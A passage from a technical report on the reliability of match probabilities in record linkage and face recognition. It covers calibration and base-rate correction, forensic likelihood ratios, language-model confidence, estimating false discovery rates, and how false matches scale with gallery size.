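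Operators work mostly in that sparse range because the software decides the clear cases itself. Suppose a system scores 10,000 pairs and is perfectly calibrated on 9,900 of them. The other 100 have scores around 0.7 and go to clerical review, but only 30 are true matches. Every score the reviewers see is about 40 percentage points too high, yet those pairs add only 0.004 to the ECE, which is about the total for RoBERTa on the citations.

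A low base rate makes the ECE look even better. In the example with two files of 1,000 people each, the system flagged 1,099 of a million pairs, and 99 of the flags were right. If it had shown a probability of 99% next to every flag, that figure would have been 90 percentage points too high. The ECE over all million pairs would still have been about 0.001, provided the unflagged pairs had accurate scores near zero. An ECE on a data sheet is hard to interpret without the base rate of the test and the number of pairs in the range where people decide.

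A useless system can have a low ECE. Kamsteeg and colleagues give the example of a model that scores every pair 0.5 on a data set in which half the pairs match. All three of their error measures would be zero, although the scores give no information about which pairs match.

Some methods for dividing work between software and people depend on accurate probabilities for mid-range scores. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes an entity-resolution system with two thresholds, in which people review the pairs that score between them. Its estimates of accuracy for a given review load rest on the assumption that the probabilities are calibrated. An agency can check the calibration by labelling only pairs from the middle range. A hundred labelled pairs with scores around 0.7 would show the share of true matches to within about nine percentage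 points either way, which is enough to detect an error of 40 points.

### Correcting for a different base rate

Calibrating scores on a test set also ties them to that set's base rate. On Abt-Buy, where 10.75% of all pairs match, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.90 would mean that 90% of pairs with that score match. To interpret the same score on data with a different base rate, one adjusts it by replacing the test set's base rate with the new one.

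The odds that belong to a calibrated score s are s/(1 − s). By Bayes' rule these are the prior odds in the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the score, so the likelihood ratio is:

LR = [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − π) / π]

Here π is the base rate in the test. A score of 0.90 gives odds of 9, and a base rate of 10.75% makes the second factor 0.8925/0.1075, or 8.30. Multiplying the two gives a likelihood ratio of about 75, which is the part of the score that comes from the two records.

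The new odds are this ratio times the prior odds in use. If one pair in 10,000 matches, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999 and the new odds are 75/9,999, or about 0.0075, which is a probability of 0.7%. The table gives the same conversion for other scores.

| Score on the test set | If 1 pair in 1,000 matches | If 1 pair in 10,000 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 0.90 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 45% | 8% |
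| 0.999 | 89% | 45% |
| 0.9999 | 98.8% | 89% |

On the scale of match weights, the correction for 1 in 10,000 subtracts the same 10.2 from every pair. Platt scaling can make this correction because its parameter b shifts every match weight by the same amount, but temperature scaling can't, because it always leaves 0.5 at 0.5. An agency can instead leave the scores alone and raise the threshold. Under the rule that Silva Filho and colleagues give, a threshold of 0.5 on the test set becomes 0.9992 in use.

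The calculation is valid only if true matches and non-matches each have the same score distribution in use as in the test. If they don't, the corrected probability can be too high or too low. Suppose the 1,710 non-matches in the Abt-Buy test were already difficult pairs of similar-looking products, and the agency's base rate is lower only because it also compares pairs with nothing in common, which all score near zero. Nine out of ten pairs scored at 0.90 would then still be matches, and the corrected figure of 0.7% would be far too low.

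The error goes the other way if the non-matches in use are harder to tell from true matches than those in the test, for example because the files include many twins or fathers and sons with the same name. More non-matches will then reach 0.90, and even 0.7% may be too high. If an agency calibrates on studio portraits and then searches with stills from a shop camera, fewer true matches will also score high, and the likelihood ratio of a high score will be lower than the test suggests.

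Labelling 300 real pairs scored near 0.90 will show whether the correction holds. If it does, about two will be matches. If 200 are matches, the assumption behind the correction is wrong, and the agency should calibrate again on its own data.

When one record has several candidates, their probabilities also cannot add up to more than one. If two people in a database each have a 0.90 probability of being the person in question, at least one figure is wrong, because they cannot both be that person. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026) describes a remedy for Splink users. The analyst chooses prior odds, turns each candidate's match weight into odds, adds "no match" as another option and rescales the results to add up to one. Two candidates with odds of 9 and a no-match option with odds of 1 then get 47%, 47% and 5%. A reviewer who sees 47% twice can tell that the evidence does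 not favor either person, which two 90% scores would have hidden.

### Reporting a likelihood ratio

Forensic laboratories often avoid needing a base rate by reporting the likelihood ratio and leaving the prior odds to the court. Geradts (2026), of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, writes in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* that face-recognition scores in casework are increasingly reported as likelihood ratios. If the ratio is 1,000, the court multiplies its prior odds by 1,000.

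The ratio needs calibration because software produces scores, which someone has to convert into ratios. Geradts does this with logistic regression, the same technique as Platt scaling, and limits how extreme the ratios can get to what the calibration data support.

Laboratories check the result with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. It needs a set of pairs whose status is known, N_s from the same person and N_d from different people:

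Cllr = ½ × [ (1/N_s) Σ log₂(1 + 1/LR) + (1/N_d) Σ log₂(1 + LR) ]

The first sum runs over the same-person pairs and the second over the different-person pairs. A different-person pair with a ratio of 1/1,000 adds about 0.001 to the second sum, and one with a ratio of 1,000 adds about 10. A perfect system has a Cllr of 0. A system that always reports a ratio of 1, which is no evidence, has a Cllr of 1, and a misleading system can have a Cllr above 1.

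Cllr averages the two groups of pairs separately, so unlike ECE, it does not improve when the test contains more easy non-matches. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) also explains how to split Cllr into two parts. The first is the lowest Cllr that recalibrating the same system could reach, which measures how well the system separates the two groups. The rest is calibration error, which can be large. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) cites work on comparing glass fragments that brought Cllr down from about 1 to 0.15, and attributes 70% of the quoted Cllr to calibration, meaning that the method told fragments apart well but the size of its ratios was off.

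The main argument for reporting a ratio is that the examiner does not know the prior odds. If other evidence has already narrowed the search to four equally likely people, a ratio of 1,000 gives a 99.7% probability that the matched person is the right one. If the police have only a pool of 10,000 people, the same ratio gives 9%. The examiner compares the two images in the same way in both situations, and only the investigators or the court know which one applies.

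The arguments against reporting a likelihood ratio are mostly practical. Somebody has to supply the prior odds and multiply them by the ratio, and a reader can easily mistake a ratio of 1,000 for odds of 1,000 to 1 that the suspect is the right person. The ratio also depends on which people the laboratory used for its different-person comparisons. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) says that the validation data should resemble the conditions of the case as closely as possible. Few laboratories have much data of that kind.

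A likelihood ratio calculated from the similarity score alone doesn't account for how unusual a face is. Two photographs of an unusual face can get the same score, and therefore the same ratio, as two photographs of an ordinary face. But the unusual face is stronger evidence because fewer strangers would match it.

Whether these objections matter depends on who receives the figure. A court hears the other evidence and can weigh it. An officer with a candidate list usually has no prior, but the agency that runs the searches can estimate from its records how often the person searched for is in the gallery. The agency should probably give the officer a match probability as well as the ratio, or at least show what the ratio means for several priors.

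### Face scores

Geradts tested eight face-recognition systems, including a commercial product in forensic use, on computer-generated photographs of 4,991 invented people. The commercial system had a Cllr of 0.115 on good photographs, 0.127 on simulated security-camera stills, and 0.347 on simulated video. For one of the other systems, a score conversion that accounted for image quality lowered the Cllr on video from 0.44 to 0.26, so a laboratory that ignores image quality can get considerably less reliable results.

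Geradts then took a calibration fitted to the synthetic stills and applied it to real surveillance images of 130 people. The Cllr was 0.020, against 0.018 for a calibration fitted to the real images. This is encouraging for laboratories without labelled images, but the result depended on an extra step that adjusts each score using the probe's scores against 600 other faces. Without that step, the Cllr was 0.13. A variant of the step gave ratios above 1 to between 4% and 7% of different-person pairs. Geradts chose the successful combination after comparing several, and says it needs confirmation on other images.

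The test also shows that a setting can change which images a calibration covers. With its default minimum face size, the commercial system found no face in 22% of the images, mostly camera images with small faces. A laboratory that kept the default would have calibrated only on the easier images.

A single conversion for all faces also introduces errors. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, show that the same cosine similarity corresponds to different match probabilities in different regions of the space in which the network places faces. The errors differ between population groups, as a later section describes. Their conversion uses the midpoint between the two embeddings as well as the score, so it can rank pairs differently than the score alone would.

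The gains were uneven. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, one standard network recognised 61.7% of the true pairs in a benchmark balanced by ethnicity. Two versions of the new conversion raised this to 63.7% and 64.9%, but an older method that groups similar faces reached 65.9%. With a third version, a small neural network with more than half a million parameters, recognition fell from 62.9% to 44.7% on the smallest benchmark, which has only 6,000 pairs.

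### Confidence from language models

A user can estimate a language model's confidence in a match by asking it for a number, reading the probability it assigns to the word "yes", or repeating the question and counting how often the answers agree. Researchers tested all three methods in 2025 and 2026, and none gave a dependable probability without labelled data.

A model's stated confidence can still be useful for ranking matches. In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, Huang, Pei and Wang (2026) had two models match 2,000 payment descriptions to merchants and state a confidence for each match. They kept a match only if both models chose the same merchant. Requiring a stated confidence of at least 0.70 left 1,100 matches, of which 98.9% were right. Raising the minimum to 0.86 left 938 matches, with 99.5% right, and raising it to 0.95 left 467,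 with 99.8% right. Higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy, but a stated confidence of 0.70 did not mean a 70% chance of being right, and Huang, Pei and Wang treat the numbers only as a ranking.

The confidence figures could not reveal every mistake. In 46 cases both models failed to select a merchant that was on the list, even with no confidence threshold. Repeating the question also misses some errors. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (2025) reports cases in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time, so a threshold on uncertainty cannot catch the error.

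*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that equivalent ways of asking for a confidence changed the number enough to alter decisions based on a threshold. Qian's *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026) measured ECEs between 0.53 and 0.94 on a related task, extracting the names of hacker groups, software flaws and attack techniques from security reports. On the test reports, the models' stated confidences averaged 80% to 90% or more, but only 5% to 32% of their answers were right. A more expensive model did no better. Part of the error comes from strict scoring, which marked names as wrong if the reports mentioned them only as background. Agreement between repeated runs was a better guide, with an ECE of 0.16 to 0.21 for the software flaws, compared with 0.84 to 0.94 for the stated confidences.

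The probability a model gives to the word "yes" can depend on things other than the evidence, though it looks more objective. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a new company record belonged with a group of records already linked to one French company. They changed only the number of linked records the model saw. With one record, Qwen2.5-32B, a freely available model, wrongly accepted 4.5% of similarly named companies. With 16 records, it accepted 36.8%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 0.5% to 24.5%.

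The models also found many more true matches with the larger groups, but mostly because they accepted matches more readily. Their ability to tell true matches from false ones improved only a little. In groups of eight or more records, Qwen2.5-32B gave a probability of at least 0.9999 to 90% of its decisions overall and to 83% of its wrong ones. Wrong merges also led to more wrong merges, because once a group contained a record from the wrong company, the model accepted others from that company more readily.

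The false match rate did not rise on Czech and Bulgarian company records, where one record with a full address was usually enough to identify the company. The experiments covered only companies, but a file on a person that grows with every linked record could well have the same problem. Setting a single threshold on labelled data corrected it. With that threshold, five of the six freely available models found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true matches as they did when shown only the first record, with no detectable loss of precision.

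*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared language-model confidence with the older statistical method on voter records. It searched a million records for North Carolina voters who had changed address, using only name and birth year. Among the proposed matches, Splink and fastLink, which use the older method, had ECEs of 0.01 and 0.02. The package fuzzylink, which uses a language model to label pairs and trains a matcher on those labels, had an ECE of 0.07. These conditions were favourable, because the people searched for were in the file and most proposed matches were right. A search with few true matches would be a much harder test of the probabilities.

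Fuzzylink's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.25 on names written in other scripts, such as Arabic or Chinese, and its probabilities for these names were too low. Isotonic regression reduced the error to 0.01 without changing any matches, but it required a small sample of pairs with known answers, which many agencies that act on match scores do not have.

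## Estimating error rates when the true matches are unknown

An agency that links two files usually cannot count its own mistakes, because it does not know which records belong to the same person. Doidge and colleagues point out that anyone with a sure way to check a link would build that check into the linkage. The agency can still estimate the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the share of its links that join different people, and the share of true matches that it missed. Every way of estimating these rates depends on assumptions that the agency cannot fully test.

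### Reviewing a sample of links

Reviewers can examine a random sample of links and count the false ones. A simple random sample wastes much of their time, because most links have very high scores and are right. A stratified sample divides the links into score bands, takes a separate random sample from each band and weights the results by band size:

FDR = Σ W_b × p_b

W_b is band b's share of all links, and p_b is the share of reviewed links in band b that reviewers judged false. Suppose an agency has 100,000 links and its reviewers have time to check 1,000.

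| Match probability | Links | Reviewed | Judged false | Estimated false links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | 80,000 | 400 | 2 (0.5%) | 400 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 15,000 | 300 | 15 (5%) | 750 |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 5,000 | 300 | 90 (30%) | 1,500 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 107 | 2,650 |

The estimated FDR is 2.65%. Dividing 107 by 1,000 would give 10.7%, about four times as high, because the reviewers deliberately checked more of the doubtful links. The standard error is the square root of Σ W_b² × p_b(1 − p_b) / n_b, where n_b is the number reviewed in the band. It is 0.36 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.9% to 3.4% (±1.96 standard errors). A simple random sample would need about 1,900 reviewed links to be as precise.

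The top band's estimate is the weakest because it rests on two false links in a sample of 400. An exact interval for that rate runs from 0.06% to 1.8%, so the band could contain anywhere from about 50 to 1,400 false links. Combining exact limits for all three bands gives an interval of about 2.1% to 3.8%, which is safer to report.

*Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* tests this kind of sampling on simulated reviews of candidate pairs in ten score bands. The share of true matches rises from 0.17% in the lowest band to 99.99% in the highest. The framework sets each band's sample size from an assumed match rate. If that rate is wrong, the interval is wider than planned, but the estimate is not biased.

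The simulation also treats every reviewer's decision as correct, but Doidge and colleagues warn that even experienced reviewers make mistakes. If the two records lack the detail needed to tell whether they match, the reviewer's label is a guess too. If reviewers in the example wrongly rejected 1% of the true links, the estimated FDR would rise by almost a full percentage point. That is more than the interval's margin of error, and reviewing more links would not remove the error.

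### Adding up the match probabilities

Many agencies have no labeled pairs and estimate error rates from the match scores instead. If the match probabilities are calibrated, a link with a probability of 0.97 has a 3% chance of being false. The expected number of false links is the sum of 1 − P over all accepted links, where P is the match probability. Dividing that sum by the number of accepted links gives the false discovery rate (FDR). For example, three links at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 add up to 0.26 expected false links, an FDR of about 9%. The expected number of missed matches is the sum of P over all rejected pairs.

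*Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model* (Block, 2018) describes a plan to use both sums at Elections Canada, which keeps the country's voter register. The paper's decision rule has two thresholds like Fellegi and Sunter's, but expresses them as tolerances for the probability of each kind of error. Pairs between the thresholds would need more information, but contacting voters about them is not realistic, so the agency keeps only one tolerance and leaves the other kind of error uncontrolled. It considers a false link the worse error because it can corrupt a voter's record or drop a legitimate voter from the list, and is harder to undo.

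Block gets the probability from birth dates. The method takes a group of pairs that look alike in every other way, such as pairs with the same name and different addresses, and counts how many agree on the birth date. Call that share r. In the notation of the earlier section, m is the chance of agreement for true matches and u the chance for different people. Since r is a mixture of the two, the match probability of a pair that agrees is:

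P = m(r − u) / [r(m − u)]

A 2014 check of 49,000 records found that pairs belonging to the same person agree on birth date 98.77% of the time (m). Based on the register, the chance that two different people share a typical birth date (u) is about 0.01%. If 40% of the pairs in a group agree, the probability that an agreeing pair is a true match (P) is above 99.9%. If only one pair in 1,000 agrees, P is 90%, so one in ten of the agreeing pairs is a coincidence.

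The formula doesn't require name and address to be independent, which is an advantage over the usual model. But it assumes that different people share a birth date only by chance. Twins violate this assumption, and so do first names that were popular for only a few years, because strangers with such a name are often about the same age. If u for one of these names were 0.03% instead of 0.01%, the 90% would fall to 70%, and the true number of false links would be three times the estimate. Block reports no measured error rates but hopes to compare the results with other methods later.

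### When the fields are dependent

Errors in the probabilities carry over to the sums. In the earlier worked example, the dependence between first name and surname raises the FDR among pairs that agree on all three fields from 0.05% to 0.45%, but summing the probabilities would still give 0.05%.

An agency can look for this problem without labels. Resnick compares the number of pairs the model predicts for each agreement pattern with the actual number in the files, and adjusts the settings until the two are as close as possible. On simulated pairs with dependent fields, the estimated match rates for individual patterns were typically off by about 7.3 percentage points. Corrections for pairs of fields reduced this to 6.6 points, a modest gain for the extra parameters.

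The estimates can also fail when the files have few people in common. In *Supplementary Appendix for the Simulation Studies*, Enamorado, Fifield and Imai (2018) tested fastLink on a file of 100,000 records and one of 1,000, with typing errors in the names and 5% of most other values missing. They accepted links with a probability of at least 0.95.

| People in both files | True FDR | Estimated FDR | Matches missed | Estimated share missed |
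|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13.04% | 0.20% | 0% | 50.6% |
| 500 | 3.12% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| 800 | 0.37% | 0.00% | 0.25% | 1.4% |

In the first row, fastLink found all 200 matches and added 30 false links, but it estimated that it had made less than one false link and missed about half of the true matches. According to the appendix, fastLink controls both kinds of error well, which is fair for the last row. The appendix also reports that the error estimates are more accurate when the overlap is larger, and that a model allowing for dependent fields does better when the overlap is small. An agency that searches a large register for a short list of people faces conditions like those in the first row.

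### A test on simulated people

Alexandersson (2024), in *Supplement to “Comparing the Linkage Performance of fastLink, Splink, and Match\*Pro”*, tested the three programs for the Florida cancer registry on an invented population of Rhode Island. Match\*Pro is software from the US National Cancer Institute. The two files each had about 670,000 people, 660,227 of them in both, and contained typing errors and missing values. Because the people were invented, Alexandersson could count every matching mistake. Each program ran with and without the Social Security number, the American personal identification number.

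| Program | Social Security number | Links | False links | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastLink | yes | 604,620 | 41 | 55,648 |
| fastLink | no | 610,193 | 599 | 50,633 |
| Splink | yes | 627,319 | 4 | 32,912 |
| Splink | no | 578,729 | 3 | about 81,500 |
| Match\*Pro | yes | 436,498 | 4 | 223,733 |
| Match\*Pro | no | 442,341 | 3 | 217,889 |

The rows are not a fair comparison because the settings differ. Alexandersson required a match probability of 0.999999999 from Splink and also removed links with conflicting evidence, while fastLink's threshold was 0.95 in the first run and 0.98 in the second.

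The fastLink rows show that the program's own error estimates were unreliable. With the Social Security number, fastLink estimated 111 false links, and there were 41. When the second run replaced that number with the address, which everyone in a household shares, the estimate fell to 49 but the count of false links rose to 599. That count leaves out another 161 links to people who had no record in the second file. Those links must also be wrong, so the true number was probably 760.

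Alexandersson traced most of the 41 false links to pairs that differed in both first name and sex, which are correlated. Requiring agreement on both fields cut the false links from 41 to 19 but also removed 33,011 correct links.

Splink's probabilities were also too high. Of the 627,319 links with a probability of 0.999999999 or above, four were false, while the expected number would have been less than 0.001 if the probabilities had been calibrated. In three of the four, two different people had the same Social Security number in the data. Match\*Pro gives no match probability, so its users cannot calculate an expected number of false links this way.

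### Planting records that have no match

An agency can also add records that it knows to have no match and count how many of them the software links. Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025), in *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, borrowed the idea from protein research, where laboratories search for decoy sequences to estimate how often their software finds things that are not there. Their procedure has four steps:

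1. Generate synthetic records that resemble the larger file, equal to 10% of its size, and add them to it.
2. Link the smaller file to the enlarged one.
3. Count the links to synthetic records, which must all be false, and scale the count up to the size of the real file.
4. Divide the result by the number of links between real records.

Suppose the larger file has 10,000 records and the agency adds 1,000 synthetic ones. If 30 synthetic records get linked, multiplying by 10 to match the file's size gives an estimated 300 false links among the real records. With 4,000 links to real records, the estimated false discovery rate (FDR) is 7.5%.

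The method assumes that the synthetic records are as easy to confuse with records in the smaller file as real non-matches are, and that adding them barely changes the linkage. With less than 10% synthetic records, the estimates varied too much from run to run. With more synthetic records, the programs made fewer false links but also found fewer true ones. Because the synthetic records are random, the group advises repeating the procedure and averaging the estimates.

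They checked it on two surveys that have a hidden identifier. One linked Italian records from 2016 and 2020 by sex, birth year, region, marital status and education. The other linked American records from 1982 and 1994 by sex, state, and birth month and year. FlexRL, the group's own program, allows for recording errors and for details that change over time. BRL is an older program that does not output probabilities.

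| Survey and program | True FDR | Estimate from planted records | Estimate from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, fastLink | 70% | 64% | 13% |
| Italy, FlexRL | 42% | 43% | 32% |
| Italy, BRL | 23% | 20% | none |
| United States, fastLink | 49% | 63% | 35% |
| United States, FlexRL | 10% | 8% | 29% |

Where there were two estimates to compare, the one from the planted records was more accurate, although for fastLink on the American data both were about 14 percentage points off. The true error rates are very high because these surveys have too few fields to tell many people apart. The method clearly failed once, on a subset of the Italian data, where it estimated BRL's error rate at 17% and the true rate was 7%.

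The group then applied the method to Dutch birth records, where nobody knows the true links. They linked mothers' first and second deliveries in North Holland with each of the three programs, and the estimated FDR was at most 1%. This is reassuring for the medical studies that had already relied on such links, to the extent that the synthetic records resemble the real ones.

Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026) compared the two estimators again in *FlexRL*. On survey data from one Italian region, where occupation and sex are associated, the true FDR was 16%. Both estimates were too low, at 2% from the probabilities and 10% from the planted records. On small simulated files with independent fields, the probabilities did better for FlexRL, giving 20% against a true rate of 18%, while the planted records gave 37%. For a third program, fedmatch, both estimates were far too low, at 10% and 8% against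 a true rate of 51%. The paper recommends trusting the estimator whose assumptions are more plausible for the files in question.

The planted records could well include too few close relatives. A generator that learns how common each combination of values is will rarely produce a twin or a brother at the same address for somebody in the smaller file. Real files contain many such people, and a linkage program confuses them most easily.

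Real records can serve the same purpose if they are known to have no match. Doidge and colleagues describe a study that searched birth records for 1,046 women whose pregnancies had ended without a live birth. The software linked 124 of them to a birth, a false positive identification rate of 12%. Converting this rate to an FDR requires knowing how many of all the searched records have no match, which the agency usually does not know.

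### Links that cannot be right

Some false links are obvious once the records are joined. One person cannot have two death dates or be in two distant hospitals at the same moment. Doidge and colleagues cite a study of English hospital records in which some patients appeared to have been born twice, or admitted after they died. Agencies often delete such links and move on, but the deleted links are a sample of a larger number of false links that look plausible. The total can be estimated as:

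false links = impossible links / share of false links that would look impossible

Sex is the simplest case. Two random people differ in sex about half the time, so the number of false links is about twice the number of links between records of different sexes. With 300 such links among 100,000, the agency would estimate 600 false links, a false discovery rate (FDR) of 0.6%.

Estimating the number of false links from conflicts in recorded sex can go wrong in either direction. If the software matches on first names, most false links join two people with the same first name, who nearly always have the same sex. Perhaps 2% of the false links would then show a conflict, and 300 conflicts would mean 15,000 false links. But clerks also make mistakes. If they enter the wrong sex on 0.15% of records, 100,000 correct links would produce about 300 conflicts, because each link joins two records, and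 there might be no false links. The check also fails if the software already uses sex to reject pairs.

Death dates work better where they exist, because two different dead people almost never share one. But they provide little information about links between living people, whose records may be more or less accurate than those of the dead.

### Why missed matches are harder to count

If an agency has 100,000 links, every false link is among them, so reviewers can estimate how many are false by checking a sample. Missed matches are harder to estimate because they are scattered among all the pairs that the software rejected. In the earlier example with a trillion pairs, 4,400 true matches agreed on one field or none. Reviewers who checked a million random pairs with that little agreement would almost certainly find none of them.

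Sampling only the better candidates helps, but not much. In the lowest band of *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, about 94 of 55,466 pairs are true matches, so a sample of 500 would contain fewer than one on average. Many missed matches also have missing or wrong values, so a reviewer might not recognise them.

Summing the probabilities of rejected pairs to estimate missed matches works no better. With a trillion rejected pairs, an error of one in a billion in the average probability changes the estimate by 1,000 matches. The sum also omits pairs that blocking removed, because they have no probability. This may partly explain why fastLink estimated 55 missed matches in the Florida test when the true number was 55,648.

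A better approach is to check people known to have a match. In a study that Doidge and colleagues cite, researchers linked prisoners to a register of deaths and checked the 311 known to have died in prison. The software had failed to link 36 of them, so they would have counted as alive. This gives a direct estimate of the share of matches missed, 12%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 15%. But some of the other 275 could have been linked to the wrong death record, and prison deaths may be better documented than deaths after release.

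An agency can estimate both error rates for a whole file if it has some people known to have a match and some known to have none. Suppose the software links 88% of the first group, 12% of the second, and 50% of everyone in the file. Then half of the people in the file have a match, since 0.5 × 88% + 0.5 × 12% = 50%. Of every 100 people, about 44 get a correct link, 6 get a false one, and 6 have a match that the software misses. The FDR is 12%, because 6 of the 50 links are false, provided that the names, dates and addresses of the known cases are about as accurate as everyone else's.

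## How false matches grow with the size of the database

The risk of a false match in a face search depends on the size of the gallery as well as the software. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, using software with a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the software makes 5 million comparisons and raises about five false alarms. If one real cheat also walks in and the software recognises him, five of the six alarms are wrong. With 5,000 cheats on the list and the same threshold, the software would raise about 50 false alarms a day.

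### The formula

Suppose a gallery holds N people and the person in the probe is not one of them. Each comparison stays below the threshold with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all N stay below it with probability (1 − FMR)^N. In every other case the search returns somebody, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, the result is almost exactly N × FMR. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives both the exact formula and this approximation. The table uses the exact formula for galleries of different sizes.

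| People in the gallery | FPIR if the FMR is 1 in a million | FPIR if the FMR is 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 0.00005% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 12,000,000 | 99.9994% | 1.2% |

With 12 million people in the database and an FMR of one in a million, N × FMR is 12. This is the average number of wrong people who score at or above the threshold in each search, not a probability. The chance that no wrong person does is about 6 in a million. With an FMR of one in a billion, N × FMR is 0.012, and about one in 84 searches for someone who isn't in the database returns a match. The one-in-a-million rate that Apple gives for Face ID is therefore fine for a phone, which compares a face only with its owner's, but useless for an automatic search of 12 million people.

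The usual remedy is to raise the threshold as the gallery grows, which makes the search miss more true matches. The agency needs an FMR of 1 in 12 billion to keep the FPIR at 1 in 1,000 with 12 million people. To be 95% confident that the FMR is that low, a tester would need about 36 billion comparisons between different people with no false matches, even if the comparisons were independent. About 270,000 photographs would give that many pairs, but the pairs would not be independent, because each photograph would appear in many of them.

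Real searches are not independent either, because some faces resemble many others. If false matches cluster on a few probes, the average number per search is still N × FMR, but fewer searches contain a false match. The formula also uses one FMR for everybody, although the rate differs between population groups. NIST's fuller version adds up a separate rate for each group in the gallery.

### Algorithms that do not follow the formula

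NIST warns that a significant minority of search algorithms do not work as N separate comparisons. Some of them adjust the highest scores that strangers get, so that the FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. NIST cites an algorithm from the Chinese company SenseTime as an example that follows the formula and one from the Japanese company NEC as an example that doesn't.

Developers keep their methods secret. One possible method is to adjust each score based on the probe's scores against the rest of the gallery, similar to the extra step that improved results in Geradts's forensic tests. The same two photographs could then get different scores in different galleries.

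An agency with such an algorithm can't work out its FPIR from the FMR on a data sheet. It has to search its own gallery for people it knows aren't in it and count how often the search returns a match. Keeping FPIR constant probably also causes some missed matches. A larger gallery contains more people who resemble the probe, and software that suppresses them is likely to suppress true matches with weak scores as well.

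### Live cameras and short watchlists

Police cameras that scan passers-by for wanted people very rarely raise false alerts. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that the Metropolitan Police in London had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true, and made 962 arrests as a result. The false positive rate was 0.0003%, so the cameras must have scanned about 3.3 million faces to produce the ten false alerts.

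A short watchlist makes a rate this low much easier to reach. For a list of 10,000 names, for example, the formula would give an FMR of about one in 3.3 billion. With the same FMR, a search of the 16.5 million facial records in the Police National Database for somebody who isn't there would have an FPIR of about one in 200, which is 1,650 times the rate for the watchlist. British police ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, using candidate lists that an operator reviews.

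The 99.5% precision also depends on how many listed people walked past. About one passer-by in 1,600 was a listed person whom the software recognised. If only ten listed people had walked past, half the alerts would have been wrong, even with the same false positive rate.

The figures count only alerts, so they don't show how many wanted people passed the cameras unnoticed. POST adds that the error rate of live systems can rise by up to 9.3% outside test conditions. Still, an officer who gets a false alert can speak to the person on the spot, whereas an investigator working from a photograph taken last month has only the name the search returned.

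### Why the best wrong candidate looks so similar

The highest score among N strangers tends to rise as N grows, so the closest wrong candidate in a larger gallery tends to look more like the probe. If strangers' scores followed a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 scores would typically be about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, the highest of a million about 4.8, and the highest of 12 million about 5.2.

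*Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2023) shows this effect in real scores. The highest-scoring stranger in a search typically scored well above a randomly chosen stranger.

If one person in 100,000 has a certain combination of features, about 120 people in a gallery of 12 million have it, and the software ranks them at the top of its list for that reason. Appearing there is therefore much weaker evidence than the same resemblance in someone the police already suspect.

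Large galleries also contain more relatives. Grother reports that 0.7% of Americans are identical twins, so 12 million randomly chosen Americans would include about 84,000 of them. If the person in the probe is not in the gallery but an identical twin is, the search will probably return the twin with a very high score. In NIST's tests with 12 million people, some false matches scored as high as true ones, which Grother attributes to twins and siblings and to clerical errors. If an agency has filed one person under two identities, a correct match between the two files is counted as false, which overstates the software's error rate.

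### Searches for someone who is not in the gallery

Agencies enlarge galleries to improve the chance of including the person they are looking for. If that person is still absent, the best candidate from the larger gallery is a more convincing look-alike. The usual defence is to require a minimum match score.

Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, tried a different signal, the ranks of the top candidate's other photographs. Police galleries often hold several photographs of each person. The other photographs should also rank near the top if the candidate is the person in the probe, but much lower if the candidate is a stranger who happens to have a similar beard, expression or lighting in one picture.

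The researchers used mugshots and gave each person in the gallery four photographs. They searched for every person twice, once with that person's photographs in the gallery and once without them. They then trained a small neural network to use the ranks of the top candidate's other three photographs to predict whether the person was in the gallery. The table gives the share of searches in which each method correctly classified the person as present or absent. The results shown are for African-American men, the largest group in the test, using AdaFace, a modern face-recognition network.

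| Method | Clear photo | Blurred | Low resolution | Simulated air turbulence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the top score | 71.4% | 72.5% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| CAFace, which combines several photos of each person | 87.1% | 92.8% | 93.5% | 92.0% |
| Ranks of the other photos | 97.7% | 97.4% | 93.3% | 97.5% |

The rank-based method did best except at low resolution, where CAFace was slightly ahead. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the threshold, which the researchers set to allow a false alarm in only one search in 10,000. Nearly all its errors were therefore probably missed matches, and a lower threshold might have classified many more searches correctly. The rank-based method needs a good network. With FaceNet, an older one, it was right on only about half the low-resolution searches, which is no better than guessing.

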